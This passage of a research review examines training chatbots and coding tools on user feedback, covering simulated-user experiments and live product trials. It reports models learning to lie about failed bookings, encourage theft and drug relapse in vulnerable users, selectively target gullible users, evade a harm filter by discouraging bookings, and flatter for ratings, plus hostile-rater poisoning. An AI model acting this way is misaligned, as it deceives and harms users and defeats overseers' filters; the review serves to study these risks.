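Self-distillation is vulnerable because it depends on how the model reacts to being challenged. Suppose a model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the model tends to give way, the objection lowers the probability of "Canberra", and training then lowers it for later users too. A model that stands firm would learn almost nothing. Yao and colleagues found that every further-trained checkpoint they tested gave way to objections to some degree, so this could easily happen in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't by itself distinguish benign follow-ups from manipulative ones, and suggest adding principles to the note that tells the model how to interpret follow-ups.

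### Rewrites and user histories

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two methods they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first, the chatbot uses a user's complaint or request for changes to rewrite its earlier answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second covers requests that drew no reaction. A language model summarises the user's preferences from past conversations in up to five points, such as a liking for statistics. The chatbot then writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model picks the best and worst for someone with those preferences.

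People's preferences differ enough to make learning from individual users worthwhile. In summaries for 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to want full, informative answers, 36% wanted short ones and 14% had no clear preference.

To test the methods, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users with long histories. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge, from a summary of the user's earlier conversations, whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

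| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites that use the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without user history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with user history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Both methods beat the untrained model by a wide margin, but most of the gain didn't depend on the users' reactions. Training on rewrites made without the users' follow-ups produced 14 of the 19.5 points. Using the follow-ups added another 6 points when answers were judged for a particular user, but only half a point on a general benchmark. In a small study, ten people preferred the two methods' answers to the untrained model's 73% and 74% of the time. This supports the overall gain, though these people were not the users whose histories were used in training.

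The rewrites also needed strict filtering, without which they raised the user-based score by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The filter was a conventional reward model of general preferences. It removed any rewrite that it scored below the original and any prompt that looked unclear.

Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's output, so they replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with new ones from Llama. The users' follow-ups, however, were reactions to ChatGPT's answers. A person who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about a ChatGPT essay that is not in the training data, and Llama's essay may have been long enough.

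### Learning from the finished work

Programmers usually fix a tool's bad code themselves, and their fixes are more informative than a complaint. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used these fixes in CodeBuddy, a coding tool with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. The tool suggests code at the cursor as people type, and each user triggers an average of 273 requests a day.

When the tool receives a request, it records the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code there at that point counts as what the programmer wanted, whether or not the tool suggested it. A language model trims this code to the length of one useful suggestion, and other checks remove broken code, passwords and personal data. The developers then train the tool's model to produce the trimmed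 code directly, by ordinary imitation, without a reward model or ratings.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In a separate release to outside customers, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

This is the only one of these training methods with results from a live product, but the five-month figures are a before-and-after comparison. The team kept revising its filters and its mix of training data over that period, and users and projects may have changed too. Acceptance can also rise because a tool makes fewer or safer suggestions, and the training data deliberately included cases where the right response was to suggest nothing. Programmers accepted more of the suggestions they saw, but the share of all code that the tool wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

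Finished code is also not always good. Dong and colleagues mention the quick workaround that a programmer leaves in place to meet a deadline. The model cannot distinguish it from a proper solution, so it learns to suggest the workaround to other programmers.

### Is the feedback noisy, or are the judges missing it?

Liu and colleagues had reported a more discouraging result in 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate new answers to WildChat prompts and trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. In one version of the experiment, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint about the original answer.

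| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is a disadvantage when the request already spells everything out.

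In an example from a later study, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If a developer trains on the original request together with the improved answer, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model judged that only 48% of the pieces of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues did not make this distinction in training or when they compared new answers with and without the feedback.

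The 2026 study argues that the feedback was useful but that the automatic judges did not detect this. The study planted errors, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition, in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. It then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment explaining the mistake. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 43% to 78% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Yet when a stronger Gemini model compared the two versions of Flash's answers, it preferred the one written without the comment 38% of the time and the one written with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties.

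That could be fair if both versions had fixed the error, so the researchers looked only at cases where the comment had led to a fix and the version written without it was still wrong. The judge picked the corrected answer 55% of the time for Flash and 81% for Qwen. It did worse on errors that Flash couldn't find without help, probably because a judge with similar abilities missed them too. The versions written without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seemed to favor.

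This is good evidence that automatic judges can undervalue a correction, and most results in this field depend on such judges. It is weaker evidence for the value of real users' feedback. On real conversations, the share of answers that addressed the feedback rose from 70% to 89% for Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But a language model decided whether each answer had done so, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Users are also sometimes wrong, so an answer that follows a user's comment is not necessarily better.

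Hiding the user's follow-up from the judge clearly biases the comparison, but it cannot fully explain the earlier result either. Liu and colleagues also ran their comparison with the follow-up included in the input to the judge, a reward model. The answers written with the feedback then won 48% of the time for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat, which is close to a tie, compared with 19% and 9% without the follow-up.

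The RLHI results help to reconcile the two sides. What users wrote made a clear difference when the judge considered a particular person's preferences, but almost none on a general benchmark. Self-distillation improved general benchmarks, but by a few points at most for three of the four models. Much of the feedback in logs reflects what one person wanted on one occasion. Mistakes that every user would want fixed are a smaller part of the data, and a developer has to find them before training on the rest does harm.

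The age of the logs makes this harder. Most of the feedback is about GPT-3.5, Vicuna and other models from 2023, and much of it must describe mistakes that current models no longer make. The prompts are still realistic, but a current model could learn more from complaints about its own answers, and probably only its developer has those.

Apart from Echo, none of these projects released the trained model to the public and collected the next round of reactions. Their benchmarks can show whether a model improved after one round of training on old conversations, but not whether users would then ask for different things, whether dissatisfied users would leave, or whether a small bias would grow with each update. Pang and colleagues noticed that most of their signals made the chatbot ask more questions, and suggested that feedback on a new release could correct any excess. That feedback could also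 make the excess worse, because people tend to answer questions, and a system that rewards replies would count every answer as a success.

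## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can study many rounds of feedback and retraining by using language models to simulate the users. Each simulated user has a goal and a personality, reads the chatbot's answers, and rates them or replies. Because the researchers control the situation, they know what happened in each conversation, such as whether the chatbot booked a flight, and can compare it with the user's reaction. They can also run a year's worth of nightly updates in far less time, without the risk that someone will act on dangerous advice from the chatbot.

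The drawback is that the researchers, or the models they choose, also determine how the simulated users react. A simulation can show how training on a certain kind of feedback changes a model, but not how often real people give such feedback.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, discarded the rest, and updated the model with KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad. The updated model then talked to new users, and the rounds continued until the ratings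 stopped rising. Another copy of Llama played the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini did in the fourth.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking had gone through, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To lie that it had worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk them out of booking |
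| Advice on actions | The conversation as a whole, more highly if they had taken a risky step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more of them took the step |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model agreed with many political opinions and sometimes gave risky advice, but otherwise it behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan.

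The speed surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. A safety-trained model almost never encourages theft, but some of its answers are slightly more permissive than others. If users rate those higher, training makes the model slightly more permissive, and its most permissive answers in the next round go further.

Similar behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

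### Learning whom to exploit

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving harmful feedback, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, hinted at the difference by describing the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

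The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. The majority offered so little protection because the formula for the best policy sets the answer probabilities for each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, good feedback from everyone else doesn't affect the best answer to it. In ordinary training, learning from one prompt also changes the answers to others, but here that effect was too weak to prevent the targeting.

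The selection of conversations may also have helped, because the researchers trained on the top sixteenth, or 6.25%. If the exploitable users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples while making up only 2% of the population.

The cue could be arbitrary. In one variation, half the users were exploitable, and the chatbot could identify them only by their favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when the notes called users gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another variation, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It confused the groups much more often, behaving harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.

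Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before answering. In two conversations, the same man, three days after giving up methamphetamine, asked whether to take a small amount to get through his shifts. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that he needed the drug for his job and told him to take it. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful advice. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answers, and the researchers used an unusually insistent prompt to get it.

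### Two safeguards that backfired

As a first safeguard, the researchers continued safety training by mixing examples from public datasets of helpful and harmless answers into each round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

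The second was to filter the feedback. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed any in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions said that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception. This could be worse for users, who would eventually discover that a booking did not exist but might never suspect why the chatbot had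 asked about the weather.

Filtering had a different problem in the therapy-talk and politics experiments. The filter removed most of the harmful answers, leaving only borderline ones, but training on those still produced a chatbot that regularly gave clearly harmful answers.

### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes a factual answer when the user suggests another, and the other checks whether it praises a text more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of simulated users had rewarded it, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model.

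The behaviour spread beyond the training conversations in some cases, so narrow learning does not fully explain why the tests missed it. A model trained only on advice about risky actions, for example, also lied about failed bookings. The tests missed the behaviour because they did not include the situations in which the models misbehaved, such as a vulnerable person asking permission or a tool failing out of the user's sight.

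To find such behaviour, a developer needs to test the model on conversations like those it trained on, including the details that identify different kinds of users. Outside testers usually don't have the data to do this. Even with the right conversations, an automated judge may miss the subtler cases, as the filter did in the booking setting.

### Are the simulated ratings realistic?

Parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time. Simulated users who take up smoking or gambling on the chatbot's advice have a good experience and reward the chatbot before the conversation ends. The researchers also prompted the exploitable users to reward harmful answers, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on their ratings learned to give such answers.

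Williams and colleagues reply that they were testing whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not measuring how common it is. They also cite known weaknesses of real feedback, such as people's liking for validation. The 2% result means that the problem would remain even if most users gave good feedback. Wen and colleagues' experiments with paid judges show that real people can reward convincing wrong answers. A chatbot also usually knows more about its user than about an anonymous annotator.

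This answers the objection that most people would not behave like the simulated users. It doesn't establish that even 2% would, or that they would click often enough and reveal enough about themselves for a model to distinguish them from other users. There is good evidence for a milder version of the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that real people prefer sycophantic answers and place more trust in the models that give them. But liking an answer that takes your side in an argument is very different from rewarding a chatbot for encouraging a relapse.

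A second simulated experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), did include a check with real people. El and Zou had 20 simulated people choose between pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on the winners. Across five measures of harmful content, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. With one training method, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's.

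Real participants then compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They chose the trained model's description in 56% of 925 comparisons, so training with the simulated audience also made the descriptions more persuasive to people. Deception probably does not explain the improvement, because the share of Llama's descriptions that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

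### Learning every night for up to a year

A model can also go wrong without deliberate flaws in the feedback. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that learn from their own daily work, as an assistant on a phone might. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and that night the model trained an adapter to imitate them. Kongsilp did 127 runs, each lasting between six days and a year, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

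Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product that matches a request and buys it. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests on 50 tasks it never trains on. The first experiment changed only the judge:

| Judge | What the judge goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63 |
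| User's stated verdict | Clear praise, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and the purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23 |
| None | No training takes place | 14 |

After a week, the models that judged themselves without the user's words averaged 55, close to the 62 of those trained on the true outcome. By day 14, every self-judging run had fallen below its own day 7 score, so a one-week trial would have shown a large improvement and missed the decline.

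The decline persisted in five year-long runs. Models that judged themselves with the user's words rose to about 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run with the true outcome ended the year at 61. Kongsilp also tried three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning, but none stopped the decline.

Almost everything the models learned and lost in WebShop was the simple habit of completing a purchase. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of tasks. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, they did so in 99%, although the products matched the requests no better than before. Models whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. Subtler skills might be harder both to learn and to lose so suddenly.

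Some of the gap could come from extra training rather than from the judge's mistakes. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt and trained on pairs of failed and successful tries.

### When users are polite about failure

Kongsilp built a small, separate model to act as judge, so that models would not grade themselves. The judge is given the request and the user's reaction, but not the work itself. Its weights stay fixed, so the learning model cannot change how it is judged. The first version did fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly, averaging 40 on day 14 compared with 16 for self-judgment with the user's words. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only five runs of each.

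Kongsilp then made the users more realistic. Some complained politely, some moved on without comment, and some thanked the assistant and gave up. One user who asked for a pair of loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. A second version of the judge gave this reaction the top score, so the assistant learned from the failed attempt. In three of the five runs with this judge, the assistant learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

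A few mistakes could do so much damage partly because there were few other lessons. Failed attempts also carried more weight because they were longer and each step counted as a separate training example. A failure that ran to the 15-step limit could outweigh a three-step success by five to one. When Kongsilp counted each attempt once and trained only after five new lessons had accumulated, two of the five runs still collapsed.

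A weak model also gives its judge more failures to misread. If $q$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a failure and $b$ the chance that it accepts a success, then

$$\text{share of bad lessons} = \frac{(1-q)\,a}{(1-q)\,a + q\,b}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 5% of failures and 50% of successes. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, about 6% of its lessons are bad, compared with 36% at a 15% success rate and 66% at a 5% success rate. So the judge becomes less useful as the model gets worse, and the extra bad lessons can make the model worse still. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would break this cycle, but the nightly loop had no such step.

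The third version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and messages from users giving up as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The improvement may be smaller with other users, because the judge's training guide included an example almost identical to the message about the loafers.

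Four of the five runs with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Clear praise was so rare that they learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for models trained on the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline. Limiting a model trained on the true outcome to two lessons a day would be a good test.

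### When users cannot see the result

The WebShop users knew whether the purchase was right. To remove that advantage, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. The model changes bookings and orders in a database that customers never see, so they may thank it without realizing that it charged the wrong card. Theory predicts problems in this situation, where raters see only part of an agent's work.

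The third judge generally read the customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed as follows over 30 days:

| Tasks completed | Trained on the true outcome | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
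| Telecom, which the models never practised | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |
| All tasks | 23% → 13% | 23% → 4% |

A better reader of reactions could not have solved this problem, because the customers' words contained no sign of the failure.

Customers' misleading thanks explain only part of the decline, because models trained on the true outcome also got worse overall. About three quarters of those models' training examples came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often, and specialising in these tasks may have weakened their other skills. Customers' reactions had the clearest effect on airline tasks, where models trained on the true outcome improved slightly and models trained on the reactions almost stopped succeeding. Each group had only three runs, and changes of less than about 10 points could be noise.

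Bad lessons did not always lead to collapse. The smaller models learned from just as high a share of failures, yet their airline and retail scores stayed the same. Kongsilp attributes this to how little they learned, but that explanation is doubtful because they took in 212 lessons, nearly as many as the larger models' 232.

### How closely bad lessons track the outcome

Across 97 WebShop runs of 14 days each, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Without the runs trained on the true outcome, which had no failed attempts among their lessons and scored high, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

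Bad lessons may not fully explain the low score, because a low score also leads to bad lessons. Once a model has collapsed, it produces almost nothing but failures, so any lessons it still gets will be bad.

The first night gives better evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those finished between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 fell that low. The groups mix different versions of the judge and different kinds of users, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This gives developers a reason to check the first lessons by hand, when there are few of them and each has a large effect.

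### Hostile feedback

Some users may try to steer a model on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that even one hostile rater can change the behaviour of a model trained on unfiltered feedback, including what it presents as fact. The effect was usually weaker in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice tests, and the researchers trained small open models, not commercial systems with their own safeguards. One defence is to screen feedback before training on it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for models that learn while an attacker adapts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests modelling differences between raters, asking for more informative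 feedback, and combining ratings with rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

An atypical simulated user can still show that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it would happen in a real service requires simulated users who react as people do, in the right proportions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers on an earlier version of τ²-bench. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely objected to the agent's mistakes and rated conversations too highly. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

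Kongsilp found that 80% of the lessons were failures. That figure could be too high, because real customers might thank the model less readily or ask for proof that it had cancelled their flight. However, real customers, like the simulated ones, cannot see the database.

Simulated users can also make training on user feedback look safer than it is. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had agreed or disagreed with the user, and compared the user's actual reply with simulated ones. When the assistant endorsed a claim that an automated judge considered wrong, real users objected 12% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, objected 58% of the time, often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. A developer who used it to test whether training on users' reactions encourages sycophancy would probably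 underestimate the risk, because real users object to false agreement far less often.

Results also depend on which model simulates the users. Huang found that Luna objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user, while real users objected more often when it disagreed. Two of Anthropic's Claude models reproduced that difference fairly well but objected much too often overall. A simulator can therefore be accurate about what makes users object without being accurate about how often they do, or the reverse.

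Simulators seem more dependable for broad comparisons. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but was much worse at predicting individual judgments. The simulated people also chose different topics and were far more alike than the real ones. The real participants preferred models trained on people's preferences, and those models were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

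Training can make simulators more realistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulators' ratings of 909 conversations with the ratings given by the people who took part. Trained simulators matched them better than simulators that only followed a prompt. However, matching average ratings is not enough to study a problem that involves few users. The most worrying result from Williams and colleagues depends on 2% of users, and a simulator could match the average user closely while leaving them out. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) instead groups users by behaviour and compares how common each group is among real and simulated users.

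## Trials in live products

A company that runs an AI product can train a model on users' reactions, give it to some users and not others, and compare how the two groups behave. The people in these trials want a real answer or a working program, and nobody has told them how to react. But the company chooses what to measure, how long the trial runs and whether to publish the results.

Early examples came from chatbots built for conversation. In 2023, Meta followed its 2022 demonstration of BlenderBot 3 with BlenderBot 3x, which it fine-tuned on users' feedback, including optional written criticism. Han and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own work for this reason. Also in 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbots for entertainment, trained a reward model on signs of engagement. The app used it to reject weak candidate replies, without changing the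 chatbot's weights. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation grew by up to 70% and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai wanted these increases, but they don't distinguish people who talk for longer because they are enjoying themselves from those who find it hard to stop.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Meta's general assistant. In all three, a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight of a third reward, the score from the classifier that predicts whether a user will react with a heart.

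The researchers chose hearts partly because people who sent them were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two after first trying it, and this correlation was stronger than for thumbs-up. But people who already like the assistant may both send hearts and come back, in which case getting them to send more hearts would not make them stay. The published results of the trial include no retention figures.

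Meta assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The heart rates below come from that trial, and the helpfulness, safety and refusal scores from separate tests on fixed prompts:

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate (95% interval) | | +9.7% (1% to 19%) | +28% (19% to 37%) |
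| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain because the researchers calculated the confidence intervals as if every prompt were independent, although one person may send dozens. If repeat users made the variance even a fifth larger than the researchers assumed, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant.

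Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means that an annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it is an average over all kinds of requests, whereas the gain is 280 extra hearts per million messages. Part of the loss may have occurred because the heart reward, at a weight of 0.3, made up 23% of the total and left less training for everything else.

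The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye. When a user typed gibberish, it answered "Bye! Take care" and kept repeating the farewell. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Users often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In contrast, Pang and colleagues had found that most of their signals led BlenderBot to ask more questions.

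The extra farewells, though the easiest flaw to see, explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a farewell doubles the chance of a heart, adding farewells to another 2.1% of replies would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

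They also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from single ratings instead of pairs. They kept one answer at random from each pair in Anthropic's public comparisons and labelled it good or bad. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty with users' ratings, which is that some requests attract far more hearts than others in a live product. In the test, each prompt was equally likely to get a good or a bad label.

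### Engagement over eight releases

A different team at Meta worked on the problem for longer and gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each, typically with 10% of traffic on each side.

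The trials measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the week's measurement periods in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged. Depth alone could mislead because it rises if occasional users leave and only enthusiasts remain, but breadth would then fall. Seven of the eight releases improved on the previous version. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

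The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before release, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with 50–65% for successful releases. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. That threshold is a rule of thumb, based on one failure and a handful of successes. Version 12 is still a rare case of overoptimisation that a company has documented by comparing two versions with real users.

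The main reward in this system came from paid annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team had also trained classifiers to predict thumbs-up, hearts and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. It decided not to use them as direct rewards, for several reasons:

- People tend not to rate a clarifying question, but they do rate the final answer, so the thumbs-up classifier favoured long answers over questions.
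- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a classifier could score well by recognising the activity.
- The classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply.

The second reason matches the farewells that Han and colleagues found, though the signal and the product were different. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when choosing good replies for the next model to imitate.

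Changing the reward did not always fix the model's behavior. To keep emoji use from increasing, the team hid emojis from the reward model while it scored replies. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of the conversations in its prompts. Using logged conversations as prompts can therefore pass on an old model's habits even if the reward doesn't favor them.

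In one A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions, which is evidence from live use that nearly on-policy data is valuable. Growth also came from changes other than training. Adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7% in its own trial, and letting the model decide when to send a picture contributed to a further 2.1% increase.

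Meta treated higher engagement as success throughout. Some other qualities also improved, and the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the early versions. The published measures do not show whether people were glad, a month later, that they had spent time with the characters.

### Code completion that learns when to stay silent

Programmers react to suggestions constantly, which makes coding tools a natural place for deployment-time training. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it directly on what people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward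 for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The developers set this threshold through their choice of rewards. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

With the policy gradient, the model can learn from one suggestion and one reaction, so this method doesn't need two answers to the same request. Because the method needs fresh data, Cursor released a new checkpoint and collected reactions to it every one and a half to two hours.

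The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Nearly all the benefit is that users see about 210 fewer suggestions they don't want. This helps people who are trying to concentrate, but it comes mostly from better timing of suggestions rather than better code. Echo, the Tencent tool, showed a similar pattern, with a large rise in acceptance and a small rise in the share of code it wrote.

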